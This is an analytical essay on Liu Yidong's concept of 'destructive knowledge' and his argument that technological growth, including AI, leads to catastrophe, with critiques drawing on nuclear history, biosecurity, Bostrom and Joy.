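# Liu Yidong on "destructive knowledge" and the threat that AI poses to human survival

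## Who Liu Yidong is and what he means by destructive knowledge

Liu Yidong (刘益东, born 1961) is a Chinese historian of science who studies the dangers that science and technology pose to humanity. He is a researcher and doctoral supervisor at the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. He gives his fields as the history of science and technology, science strategy, science and society, and the philosophy of science. His central concept is "destructive knowledge" (致毁知识), roughly the core principles and techniques behind weapons and other products that could cause ruinous disaster. Liu argues that science keeps producing such knowledge, that nobody can eliminate it once it exists, and that under present conditions its growth must end in catastrophe. In recent years he has applied this argument to artificial intelligence.

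Liu dates the concept to 1999, the year of his essay *Is the Aim of Science the Pursuit of Truth?*, but he still cites a 2000 paper, *The Greatest Challenge Facing Humanity and the Transformation of Science*, for the definition. *On the Loss of Control over the Growth of Scientific and Technological Knowledge* (2002) argues that present-day societies cannot hold back the dangerous part of science while the rest grows. His 2007 book, *Intelligence Industry Revolution* (智业革命), discusses the concept at length and adds a programme for remaking science, industry and society. A 2018 article discusses "the failure of technology ethics", his claim that codes and laws cannot bind every laboratory and expert in the world. Liu (2020) combined these ideas in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major Technological Risk and the Crisis of Human Security"), where he counted twenty-two years of work on the subject.

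Liu starts from AI in two 2024 articles. In *底线思维与科技审度* ("Bottom-line Thinking and the Reconsideration of Science and Technology"), he takes the surge in AI and the weak response to it as evidence of a "high-risk society". In *应急伦理治理* ("Emergency Ethics Governance"), he calls for a halt to research on artificial general intelligence, which he describes as a new species rather than a new tool.

### The definition and its examples

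In the 2020 article, Liu defines destructive knowledge as core knowledge, such as core principles and techniques, that people can use to make products or schemes leading to ruinous disaster. Ruinous weapons are the main case. His examples from physics are nuclear fission and the chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. His examples from biology are recombinant DNA technology, which joins genetic material from different sources, and gene editing, which changes a genome at chosen places. Knowledge counts as destructive if its application, "military or malicious", has enormous destructive power, and Liu adds that this has nothing to do with whether the knowledge is good or bad. The article's English keywords use "ruin-causing knowledge", which is clumsy but closer to the Chinese.

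Under this wording, the discoverer's intentions do not matter. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who discovered fission, did what Liu calls responsible research and won a Nobel Prize for it, but fission is still the first item on the list. Past use does not matter either, and gene editing is on the list because of what somebody could do with it. The word "schemes" (方案) extends the definition beyond hardware to plans and procedures.

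Liu counts principles as well as techniques as destructive knowledge because he thinks the problem starts with science. His 2015 magazine essay *成也科技败也科技* ("Science Makes It, Science Breaks It") locates destructive knowledge there, at the source of innovation. He argues that anyone who accepts limits on technology must also accept limits on science, because discoveries tend to lead to applications. Many people who grant that technology has forbidden zones insist that science has none.

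Liu's definition doesn't say how many deaths count as "ruinous". A more serious problem is that the phrase "military or malicious", read strictly, excludes disasters that nobody intended, such as a laboratory leak or an AI system that escapes its makers' control. Liu can hardly mean to exclude these, since the same article cites American counts of leaks from biological laboratories, which rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, as part of the danger, so the phrase is probably careless drafting.

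Liu also distinguishes narrow from broad destructive knowledge, and hard from soft, and he has related terms for destructive technology and destructive innovation. The 2020 article only lists these terms and refers readers to the 2007 book for the discussion. "Hard" may mean physically dangerous, since the 2015 essay pairs destructive knowledge with "hard risk" (硬风险) and separates both from innovations that touch on public order and morals. Neither article confirms this reading.

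### Double-edged swords, dual use and information hazards

Chinese writing on the dangers of technology usually begins by calling technology a double-edged sword. Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu (2022), in *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神* ("The New Spirit of Ethical Governance under the New Situation of Technological Alienation"), say that scholars have long agreed that science has both good and bad effects, and that the metaphor comes from this consensus. Zhou Qi and Peng Yaojin (2020), in *这是生物技术的时代，也是生物安全的时代* ("This Is the Age of Biotechnology and Also the Age of Biosecurity"), use the metaphor in the ordinary way, saying that biotechnology gives medicine and research boundless hope but also brings misuse, laboratory leaks and the threat of biological weapons.

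Liu objects that the double-edged sword metaphor settles no argument, because one side can keep citing the benefits and the other the harms. His deeper objection is that it invites people to weigh the good against the bad. This works for ordinary technology such as the internet, which saves time on searching and wastes time on games, so the two partly cancel out. But the benefits of nuclear power and nuclear medicine do not cancel out a nuclear war. Liu therefore classifies knowledge as destructive because of the worst thing it makes possible, whatever else it does.

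The science writer Zhang Kaixun criticized the sword metaphor from the opposite side. He objected that it blames the wrong party, because science is a tool without values or responsibilities and people are at fault for whatever goes wrong. Liu Huajie, a philosopher at Peking University, replied in *科学不是人* ("Science Is Not a Person") in 2010 that science and people are too deeply connected to be separated. Liu Yidong agrees with Zhang that the knowledge is neither good nor bad, but he rejects the usual conclusion that we should leave the knowledge alone and improve its users.

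Two terms from English-language debates come close to destructive knowledge. Liu uses neither in 2020, so a comparison has to rest on his definition. One is dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces results that others could use to do harm. The term covers dangers of any size, including many that are small and local. In practice, a committee reviews each proposed experiment and allows it, alters it or refuses it. Liu is concerned with the knowledge that remains after a project ends. He cites the experiments on modified bird flu that a US government agency approved at the end of 2018. A dual-use reviewer would weigh the containment, the expected benefit and perhaps the plan for publication. Liu argues that even a laboratory that can contain a virus cannot contain the knowledge of how to make and copy one.

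"Information hazard" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Private facts about a person can qualify, as well as weapon designs. A weapon principle known to three people is a small hazard as long as they keep quiet. Under Liu's definition, it is destructive knowledge as soon as one of them works it out, because the definition doesn't depend on how many people know it. Secrecy can do much to contain an information hazard, but it could never satisfy Liu on its own, because he wants to stop the growth of destructive knowledge as well as its spread.

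### Where core knowledge ends

The definition depends on the word "core", which is hard to apply precisely, as the history of fission shows. Henri Becquerel found radioactivity in 1896, Ernest Rutherford the atomic nucleus in 1911 and James Chadwick the neutron in 1932. Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first bombs followed in 1945. Nobody can build such a bomb without knowing about neutrons, so on a generous reading Chadwick's discovery qualifies too. Liu's list starts with fission, which seems sensible, but no rule in the definition requires it to start there.

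Whether a piece of knowledge is destructive depends on what else is known, so it can become destructive years after its discovery. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. It was then a speculation about neutrons. By early 1939, physicists knew of such an element, and Szilard's idea, though unchanged, had become part of the concept of a weapon.

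Liu comes close to admitting this in what he calls the forbidden-zone dilemma. People can reach new knowledge only from neighbouring knowledge they already have. Nobody can tell that a line of research deserves a ban until the neighbouring pieces are in place, and by then nobody can stop it. He presents this as a problem for regulators, but it is equally a problem for his concept, because nobody can tell in advance which future knowledge will count as destructive.

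Virus genomes are another test of the definition. In 2015 Liu pointed out that ordinary people could already download the gene sequences of smallpox and the 1918 influenza, though for most of them these were only letters on a screen. With better DNA synthesisers, a user could enter the sequence and receive the genetic material, and perhaps before long the virus itself. In 2020 Liu cited a Swiss team that had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus synthetically. He said this did not prove that the pandemic began in a laboratory, only that a virus synthesised in one could do the same damage. But vaccine makers want these sequences as much as attackers do, and the designers of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked from the published genome.

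The vaccine does not exclude the sequence from Liu's definition, because destructive knowledge can also have benefits. It is less clear whether the sequence meets the definition in the first place. A genome is neither a principle nor a technique, so it could qualify only under the words "and the like". It also does nothing without a synthesiser and the skill to turn genetic material into a working virus. If the sequence is core knowledge, the synthesis method must be too, and perhaps the chemistry behind it. If only the method is core, Liu has much less reason to worry about downloads.

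Defining "core" knowledge as knowledge that suffices for the disaster with no further research would exclude fission, because the Manhattan Project still had to learn how to enrich uranium and compress plutonium. A definition that covered everything the disaster requires would include even calculus and metallurgy. Liu needs something in between, perhaps the last missing piece or the piece with the fewest other uses, but his 2020 article offers no test for finding it. This hardly matters in hindsight, since nobody will dispute that fission counts. But Liu built the concept to help decide in advance which knowledge to produce, and the gap is serious for that purpose.

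The nuclear examples make the boundary look sharper than it is elsewhere. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), warn that people who reason about AI from nuclear technology stress the similarities and overlook differences in what the technologies are and how they take effect. They are writing about international security, not Liu, but their warning also applies to his argument. Nuclear weapons depended on a few decisive discoveries, such as fission, and it is hard to name an equivalent for AI.

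A second mismatch is that Liu's concept fits his biological examples better than the nuclear ones he puts first. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, and a lack of fissile material holds most would-be bomb makers back. Liu himself remarks that biological, nanotechnological and AI weapons do not depend on scarce materials in this way. This partly supports his argument, because where materials are easy to get, knowledge is a larger part of the barrier and losing control of it is more dangerous.

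### Reception in China

Liu Xiaoting, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, endorses Liu Yidong's idea most fully. His 2020 paper *风险本质与发展转型* ("The Nature of Risks and the Transformation of Development") lists "destructive knowledge" among its English keywords. He argues that the study of major risks should replace the double-edged-sword model, which he considers simple and crude, with a systematic "destructive" model (致毁模式), because technological risk comes from risky technology and destructive knowledge is the most critical kind. He credits Liu Yidong with showing that major technological risk is impossible to eliminate because this knowledge grows irreversibly.

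He says little more about it, and he does not examine the definition or explain how the new model would work. He attributes the argument to a book called *Destructive Knowledge*, but he cites a 2016 article there.

Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on the Risks of Artificial Intelligence"), also adopts the term, dates it to 1999 and reports Liu's view that AI can itself produce destructive knowledge. Neither endorsement is independent, because both articles appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Engineering Studies* as Liu's own, Liu cites Liu Xiaoting, and Wang works at Liu's institute on the same grant.

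Few citations of Liu's work come from outside this circle. Wang and Gao do not cite him or use the term "destructive knowledge", though they discuss many of the same topics, including capital and political rivalry as drivers of technology, weapons that could annihilate humanity, and forbidden zones for research.

His broader phrase, "major technological risk" (科技重大风险), is more widely used. A committee of the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature held a symposium under that heading in September 2022, and Xu Xu, Qiao Yan and Chen Fan (2025) treat it as a field of study in *科技重大风险研究的范式问题与价值探究* ("Research on the Paradigm and Value of Mega-risk in Science and Technology"). In their abstract, they trace the field's history through two attempts to quantify risk, by Baruch Fischhoff in the early 1980s and Martin Peterson in this century.

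Critics are even scarcer, and none seems to have addressed the concept by name. Mao Letang and Dong Meizhen (2003) came closest with a general complaint in *对“科技批判”的批判* ("A Critique of the 'Critique of Science and Technology'"), which accused critics of technology in China and abroad of sliding into pessimism and hostility to science through errors of logic. A sceptic could make the same charge against Liu, but it would not address the difficulty over "core", on which no one appears to have challenged him.

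Mainstream policy writing has meanwhile kept the older view of science. *前沿科技的伦理风险* ("Ethical Risks of Frontier Science and Technology"), a 2024 paper by Lu Xiao, Liu Huihui and colleagues in the bulletin of Liu Yidong's academy, starts from the premise that science drives development and may also become a source of danger. It lists catastrophe as one of seven kinds of risk.

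## The argument that destructive knowledge must end in catastrophe

Liu thinks science is heading toward catastrophe because, under present conditions, nobody can keep its most destructive knowledge from growing and spreading while the rest continues to grow. If somebody could, humanity could have the medicine without the weapons, and his alarm would be misplaced.

### The premises and the force behind them

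Liu's 2020 article bases this answer on four premises. The first is that the benefits of frontier technology cannot offset its harms. The second is that the growth of knowledge is irreversible. A government can destroy its nuclear weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. The third is that knowledge tends to be applied. He sees research and development as the institutional form of this tendency, and he argues that the most destructive knowledge is the hardest to leave unused, because countries that fall behind get beaten. The fourth is that research perpetuates itself endlessly. Each result creates new wants as well as meeting old ones, and curiosity, the race for priority, competition and capital sustain the process.

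The force behind all this is "extensive innovation" (粗放式创新), which means innovating for profit and competitive advantage while leaving others to bear the dangers. Liu's 2015 essay gives the example of a village paper mill in an unspoilt valley. The mill pollutes the water, and the owner keeps most of the money while the neighbours and the ecosystem suffer most of the harm. Liu then compares the United States to this mill, saying it grows fast because the whole world shares the risks of its inventions.

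Liu also argues that technological development can't stop. A computer chip lasts seven or eight years, but a chipmaker that waited for its chips to wear out would go out of business, so it has to sell a better one long before then. By Liu's figures, companies provide 70 to 80 per cent of jobs, so governments also need companies to keep selling upgrades.

This explains consumer electronics better than it explains weapons. The Manhattan Project was a government programme, and the Soviet Union built a nuclear arsenal and a vast biological weapons programme without a market economy. Liu accounts for such cases with the "competition-mode trap" (竞争方式陷阱), in which rivals intent on beating each other overlook what their way of competing does to both. Rivalry between states is close to essential to his argument, which could do without the paper mill.

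Liu concluded from these premises in 2002 that societies cannot produce knowledge selectively. He repeated the conclusion in 2020 and gave 26 reasons why destructive knowledge must grow and be used along with other knowledge. He argues that the danger therefore accumulates, and that at some point disaster becomes certain unless people stop the process in time. The claim applies to the mainstream model of developed countries, which fuses science with the economy.

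The 2020 article gives the number 26 and refers readers to the 2002 paper for the reasons. It does list six reasons for a closely related claim, that people can develop the good side of technology but can hardly avoid the bad:

- People disagree about what counts as a harm, and an atomic bomb is an asset to a general.
- Some harms appear late, as with the pesticide DDT.
- Firms leave known harms in place to save money.
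- A published result gets every use that anybody can think of, and its good uses do not cancel the bad.
- Competition forces dangerous technology on people who would rather do without it.
- The power to destroy will always tempt somebody.

These are good reasons to expect selection to be difficult and imperfect. They don't make it impossible, and adding more reasons of the same kind wouldn't either, because such obstacles vary from case to case and societies sometimes overcome them.

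### Harms that benefits cannot offset

The first premise may mean that benefits cannot make up for a catastrophe, as no amount of nuclear medicine would make up for a nuclear war. Few people would dispute that. It may also mean that one technology cannot prevent the harm another makes possible. The argument that disaster is certain depends on this second claim as well, and vaccines and software patches are evidence against it.

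The smallpox sequence that worries Liu is less dangerous when the world keeps stocks of smallpox vaccine. Software is a clearer example, because programmers also need to know about a flaw to repair it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had patched in March. Computers with the patch were safe from that route of attack, even though the knowledge behind it was public by then.

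Both defences need time to work. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and by the time Britain authorised the first mRNA vaccine that December, the disease had killed about 1.5 million people. WannaCry damaged machines whose owners had not installed an available patch. AI may shorten the time available. Leading AI scientists at a meeting in London warned that non-state actors with limited skills may acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, according to a report by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will be faster.

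Liu has a reply, though he does not discuss vaccines or patches by name. He argues that creating a risk is easy, recognising it is harder and controlling it is harder still, because people can create a risk without the agreement needed to control it. He adds that people with less ability struggle to detect what people with more ability have hidden. He compares this to doping in sport, where the chemists tend to stay ahead of the testers. The comparison supports his argument more than he says, because testers can store a sample and catch an athlete years later, but a late discovery is of little use against an engineered pandemic.

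Liu argues that repairing a gap often means changing its entrenched causes as well, so starting afresh may be easier. This argument is convincing for an arms race but much less so for a line of faulty code.

Liu Xiaoting, who endorses Liu Yidong's idea, goes further. He calls it suicidal to keep using new technology to fix the problems of old technology, and he argues from systems theory that only resources from outside a system can rescue it. This argument is too broad, because it would also rule out the smallpox vaccine. The premise holds for nuclear war, against which nobody has a dependable defence. For biology and software, it holds only where defences can't keep up with attacks, which is an empirical matter and can change.

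### Knowledge that nobody can unlearn

The claim that knowledge is irreversible looks like the safest of the four. Fan Chunping (2020) restates it in *自消解性* ("Self-Dissolution"), saying that knowledge is a kind of information, and that people can share information but cannot destroy it. Fan works at the Beijing Institute of Technology and was writing in the same journal issue as Liu, so he is repeating Liu's view, not testing it independently.

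The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had challenged the idea in a 1995 paper on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons and the role of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. They interviewed American weapons designers, who described a craft that depended on judgement and took years to learn. They also argued that later nuclear programmes should have been much faster than the first if blueprints and textbooks were enough. Britain needed more than five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test in 1952, longer than the Manhattan Project, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designing stopped and the designers died without successors, the world would in an important but qualified sense have uninvented the bomb.

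Britain's delay was partly due to shortages of money and fissile material, which weakens the comparison. A later American case is clearer. When the United States decided to refurbish its W76 warheads in the 2000s, it found that it no longer knew how to make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank. The old plant had closed, the records were sparse and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers eventually discovered that the original product had depended on an impurity whose importance its makers had never recognised.

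Fogbank shows that knowledge can decay but that a determined state can recover it, in this case within years. Liu's premise therefore needs a small correction, because skills, unlike principles, last only as long as somebody practises them. The correction matters most for small groups. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 it killed nobody, because it was using a harmless vaccine strain.

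Liu doesn't discuss tacit knowledge in the 2020 article, but his other premises suggest an answer. Skills fade only if everybody stops using them, and rivals who fear each other will not stop. On that reading, irreversibility results partly from competition, and an agreement that ended the competition would let some of the knowledge decay.

### Research that people abandon, and research that never ends

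Anyone who argues that knowledge tends to be applied needs to explain why people have abandoned some technologies. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and took them apart around 1990. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. Scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, but there is still no proof that anyone has cloned a human baby.

Other cases support Liu's argument. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons but secretly enlarged its own programme. American engineers ground-tested the engine for a nuclear-powered cruise missile before the US government cancelled the project in 1964. Russia announced a missile of that kind in 2018 and reported a long test flight in 2025. Liu also points out that the biological weapons treaty allows defensive research, which several countries pursue.

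The cases suggest that usefulness drives application more than destructive power does. Germ weapons can kill enormous numbers of people, but they are hard to aim and may come back on the user, which made them easier for generals to give up. That contradicts Liu Yidong's remark that the most destructive knowledge is the most certain to find use. This is limited reassurance, because a terrorist sect may not care about aim. Liu Xiaoting concedes that the nuclear powers, though they quarrel, work together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. So states can restrain the spread of an application even while they keep it themselves.

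Liu supports the premise of endless research mainly with quotations, which are evidence of scientists' attitudes. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, said that scientists find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, spoke of a moral duty to go forward. *“知识爆炸”说不可轻信* ("Do Not Lightly Believe in the 'Knowledge Explosion'"), by the historian of science Xu Fei, argues that the stronger claim of an explosion of knowledge rests on loose and even mistaken grounds. Liu can accept this, since his argument requires only that research continue.

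Liu's argument depends on the claim that continued research will keep turning up new dangers, but that doesn't follow. Explorers once kept finding new continents, and then there were none left. A field may likewise keep producing discoveries long after it has produced its last ruinous one. Nobody knows whether biology is such a field, so the possibility leaves a gap in the proof but gives no reason to be confident that catastrophe will be avoided.

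### From growing danger to certain disaster

Even if all four premises are true and the stock of destructive knowledge only grows, disaster is not certain, because the risk in a given year depends on the safeguards as well as the stock. The arithmetic that follows uses illustrative figures, not Liu's, as he gives no yearly probabilities in his 2020 statement of the argument.

If the risk of disaster in successive years is *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, each counted on the assumption that none has happened before, the chance of escaping for *N* years is

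(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

As long as no single year's risk reaches 100%, this product shrinks to zero if and only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. If the sum levels off, the chance of never suffering the disaster is above zero.

| Yearly risk | Chance of disaster within 100 years | Chance of disaster eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 9.5% | 100% |
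| Constant at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1%, doubling every 20 years | 59% | 100% |
| About 1%, falling slowly to 0.5% after a century | 50% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 14% | 14% |

The row with the doubling risk is closest to Liu's view that the probability of disaster keeps rising. The two bottom rows show what his critics would have to establish. In the slowly improving world, the risk in year *n* is 1/(100 + *n*), which falls every year, yet disaster still comes eventually. In the world where the risk halves every decade, the chance of never suffering a disaster stays near 86%. Disaster is therefore certain only if a fifth premise holds, that safeguards do not improve fast enough. Liu believes this and tries to support it by claiming that ethics, law and deterrence all have serious holes. Without that claim, the other four premises establish that the stock of dangerous knowledge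 grows, but not when, or whether, somebody will use it.

A catastrophe that is certain to happen may still be far off. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year, disaster is certain in the long run, but the chance of avoiding it for a century is just over 90%. Liu's demand for urgent action requires a high or fast-rising risk, which is a further claim. He also mixes two accounts of how the danger grows. In one, it builds up until it crosses a threshold and disaster must follow, while in the other, disaster becomes more likely each year. Only the second has an obvious mechanism, because knowledge doesn't cause a disaster just by accumulating.

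One objection is that there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Liu attributes this to luck, and the arithmetic partly supports him. If the risk were a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 81 years to 2026 would be about 44%, so the record would not be surprising. At a constant 5% a year, the chance would be less than 2%. The record is therefore evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, but it can't show whether the world has been fairly safe or has just been lucky.

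### The accident figures

Liu Yidong's main statistical evidence that the danger is rising comes from a 2008 dissertation by Liu Wen, who counted about 6,152 technological disasters between 1900 and 2006. The number grew almost exponentially, and 92% of the disasters happened in roughly the last thirty years of that period. That is nearly 190 a year, compared with six or seven a year before. The earlier figure is hard to believe, given how many mine explosions, shipwrecks and railway crashes there were in those years.

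The database appears to be EM-DAT, which a research centre in Belgium set up in 1988 with support from the World Health Organization. Its compilers had to reconstruct earlier decades from whatever records survived. Some of the growth is surely real, since there are more people, factories and vehicles to have accidents. But the disasters counted are largely transport and industrial accidents, such as ferry sinkings, and an increase in these is very weak evidence about the odds of an engineered plague.

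The American counts of laboratory leaks are more relevant. They rose about seventeen-fold between 2004 and 2010. Liu connects this with the spread of high-containment laboratories, whose number he says grew by about two times between 2004 and 2014. Even if that means the number tripled, it explains only a fraction of the increase. Laboratories more likely became far readier to report leaks than far more careless in those six years, because the federal reporting system was still new. Better reporting is itself a safeguard, so part of Liu's evidence for growing danger may reflect an improvement. The figures do show that leaks from well-funded laboratories number in the hundreds.

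Liu relies on a much weaker source for his claim that the American military ran about 130 biological weapons research facilities, and for related claims about pathogens aimed at particular races. The source is an article by Larry Romanoff on Global Research, a Canadian website known for conspiracy theories. Such serious accusations need documentary evidence. Liu's argument doesn't need these claims, because the risks of defensive research and laboratory accidents don't depend on them.

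### Joy, Bostrom and existential-risk research

The best-known English-language argument similar to Liu's is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because these technologies require knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities. He wrote that truth "cannot be the highest goal" if unlimited development of knowledge threatens extinction, in a passage reproduced in Stanford University's *Suggested Solutions*.

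The sentence could almost be an answer to the title of Liu's 1999 essay, *Is the Aim of Science the Pursuit of Truth?*, though the essay came first. There is no evidence that either man influenced the other at the time. Liu knew of Joy's article by 2015, when he cited it in an essay.

Joy puts far more weight than Liu does on self-replication. An engineered organism or a tiny robot could copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once, so a single mistake might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He also feared that people's growing dependence on intelligent machines might lead to humanity's displacement without any war or accident. He drew hope from the American renunciation of biological weapons, which he saw as a sign that societies can give up dangerous technologies. Liu uses his 26 reasons to argue that societies can't do this without a change of system.

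Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 working paper published in a journal in 2019, is more exact. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little capacity to stop individuals before they act, the world has little capacity to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives differ so widely that some would destroy civilisation. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in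 world output lasting over a decade.

Liu's definition of destructive knowledge has no threshold of this kind. Bostrom also describes dangers that need no malice, such as a technology that rewards whichever power strikes first, or one that lets millions of people each do a little harm that adds up to disaster. His argument doesn't depend on danger accumulating, because a single draw can be fatal after a thousand harmless ones. He offers it as a hypothesis and leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, whereas Liu thinks people have already drawn several and are drawing more. Both see the way the world is organised by default as the problem, but Bostrom's remedies centre on preventive policing and global governance, and Liu's on control over research itself.

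Liu nevertheless strongly criticizes the field that Bostrom helped to found, the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. His 2020 article praises Bostrom's work on defining and classifying these risks but objects that the field groups technology with asteroids, though the two kinds of risk differ in nature. His main example is *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a 2017 report from Bostrom's circle that recommends more international cooperation. Liu objects that it never addresses what is wrong with the prevailing model of science and the economy, or why existing safeguards fail. He adds that researchers propose remedies without asking whether anyone can complete them in time.

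The complaint about deadlines is good. The complaint about the world order is unfair to Bostrom, whose vulnerable-world paper is almost entirely about that subject and is missing from Liu's reference list. Liu also attributes to Seth Baum, Grant Wilson and others the view that global catastrophes are severe but improbable. He dismisses this view as a cliché and says his own findings are the opposite. Yet in 2015 he himself reported Bostrom's estimate that the chance of human extinction this century was at least 20%.

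## Why Liu thinks existing safeguards fail, and where AI comes in

Liu's forecast of certain disaster depends on safeguards falling behind the danger, and he spends nearly half of his 2020 article arguing that they do. He uses the term "science and technology crisis" (科技危机) for a situation in which major technological risks grow while the defences against them fail. In the article, he compares technology to a vehicle with plenty of power, no brakes and almost no steering.

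He lists ten gaps in humanity's defences:

1. Ethical codes, laws and safety inspections cannot reach everybody.
2. Making scientists more responsible does not prevent disaster.
3. Mutual deterrence does not keep anyone safe.
4. People can develop the benefits of technology but can hardly avoid its harms.
5. Overseers cannot detect dangers that abler people create.
6. Societies notice gaps late and struggle to repair them.
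7. Societies cannot choose which knowledge to produce.
8. The Western way of developing science has inborn flaws and resists change.
9. Societies fail to correct their largest mistakes.
10. Research on major technological risk is thin.

Liu admits that some of these overlap and that the list is incomplete. It is also uneven, because one item, the flaws of Western science, is a cause of risk rather than a defence against it. Another, the inability to choose which knowledge to produce, is the conclusion Liu drew from his four premises, so it can't also be further evidence that safeguards fail. The gaps in ethics and law, responsible research, deterrence and detection add most to his argument.

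### Ethics and law

Liu begins his case for "the failure of technology ethics" by contrasting science with ordinary life. Rules work well enough in ordinary life even when a few people break them, because a few offenders do limited harm. But a scientific discovery has the same effect whether it is made once or a hundred times. He counts 233 countries and regions with differing rules, and adds that the high seas and desert islands are even harder to monitor. Hackers and rogue scientists ignore the rules wherever they are.

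His example is the "three-parent" baby born in 2016. The technique moves the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit a disease carried in the mother's mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. American law blocked the procedure, so an American team went to Mexico. According to a 2017 letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, the team had made the embryo in the United States and exported it, so American rules had also failed within the United States.

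The example shows how easily people get round a ban, but it has little to do with ruinous disaster. Britain legalised the same technique in 2015 and licenses its medical use case by case. Such differences between national laws are a problem for anyone who wants a single world standard.

Li Zhengfeng, who studies science policy at Tsinghua University, describes the same weakness in the China News Service interview *Without ethics, will technology backfire on humanity?* He says researchers who cannot do a study in a country with strict norms take it to one with weak norms, a practice he calls "ethics-dumping." Li concludes that countries need international standards and conventions. Liu wants worldwide rules too, but he thinks ordinary ones would have the same weakness.

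How serious the holes are depends on how many places can do the dangerous work, which Liu doesn't estimate. Suppose each of the 233 jurisdictions has a 99% chance of keeping all its laboratories compliant, independently of the others. The chance that they all succeed is 0.99²³³, or about 10%. If only ten jurisdictions have laboratories capable of the work, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the objection is much stronger for a procedure that any good fertility clinic can learn than for enriching uranium.

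### Responsible research

Liu thinks more responsible scientists would not close the gap, because a few irresponsible people are enough to cause a disaster and responsible people can cause one too. His example is again Otto Hahn. Hahn's Nobel Prize is poor evidence that he was responsible, since the prize is given for discoveries, whatever their consequences. But he was doing ordinary chemistry on uranium that he had bombarded with neutrons, and an ethics committee in 1938 would have had no grounds to stop him.

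Liu also argues that whether an innovation seems responsible depends on one's standpoint. Albert Einstein urged the United States to work on a bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. To Americans at war, the Manhattan Project was responsible innovation, but Liu writes that from the standpoint of humanity, developing nuclear weapons is the most irresponsible innovation of all.

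The history supports relativism a little less than Liu suggests. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project out of the same fear as Einstein, and he left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its attempt. He was applying the same standard to new facts. But almost all his colleagues stayed and the work went on, so the episode supports Liu's more basic point that one person's conscience cannot stop a programme.

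He has a similar complaint about "responsible research and innovation", a European policy movement that tries to build ethics into research from the start. He says its supporters never asked which research was the most dangerous, and then Europe moved on to open science.

### Deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither attacks. Liu thinks the absence of nuclear war since 1945 has misled people into expecting a similar balance for genetic, nanotechnological and AI weapons. These weapons need no scarce materials, so governments cannot keep them to themselves. Hackers, company laboratories and terrorists can use research platforms open to the whole world, and leaks and thefts occur at laboratories.

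Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A small sect may meet neither condition. Deterrence also cannot prevent accidents, since nobody decides to have one, and Liu points out that a "defensive" germ programme could start a global epidemic by mistake. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai also warn that people who see AI rivalry between China and the United States as a second Cold War overlook everyone else. Still, Liu goes too far when he concludes that there is no case at all for developing advanced weapons, because the threat of retaliation may restrain governments even if it has no effect on terrorists.

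His remark about materials applies only partly to AI. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce enough that the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. In this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons. But once somebody has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing, and running it takes far less computing power than training it.

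### Detecting what abler people hide

The doping chemists who stay ahead of the testers are an example of what Liu calls a "law" (高位蒙蔽定律, roughly "the law of concealment from above"), as is the second-rate military adviser who cannot see through a first-rate adviser's trap. Liu applies the law to technical skill, research, policy advice and even emotional ability.

It is a tendency at best, because checking is often easier than making. Anybody can multiply two large prime numbers to confirm that they give a certain product, but finding them from the product alone may be extremely hard. An accountant of modest talent can catch a brilliant fraudster whose bank statements don't match. These checks work because the checker knows what to look for. Liu is concerned with cases where the checker doesn't, such as an inspector who visits a laboratory without knowing what a new kind of danger would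 look like.

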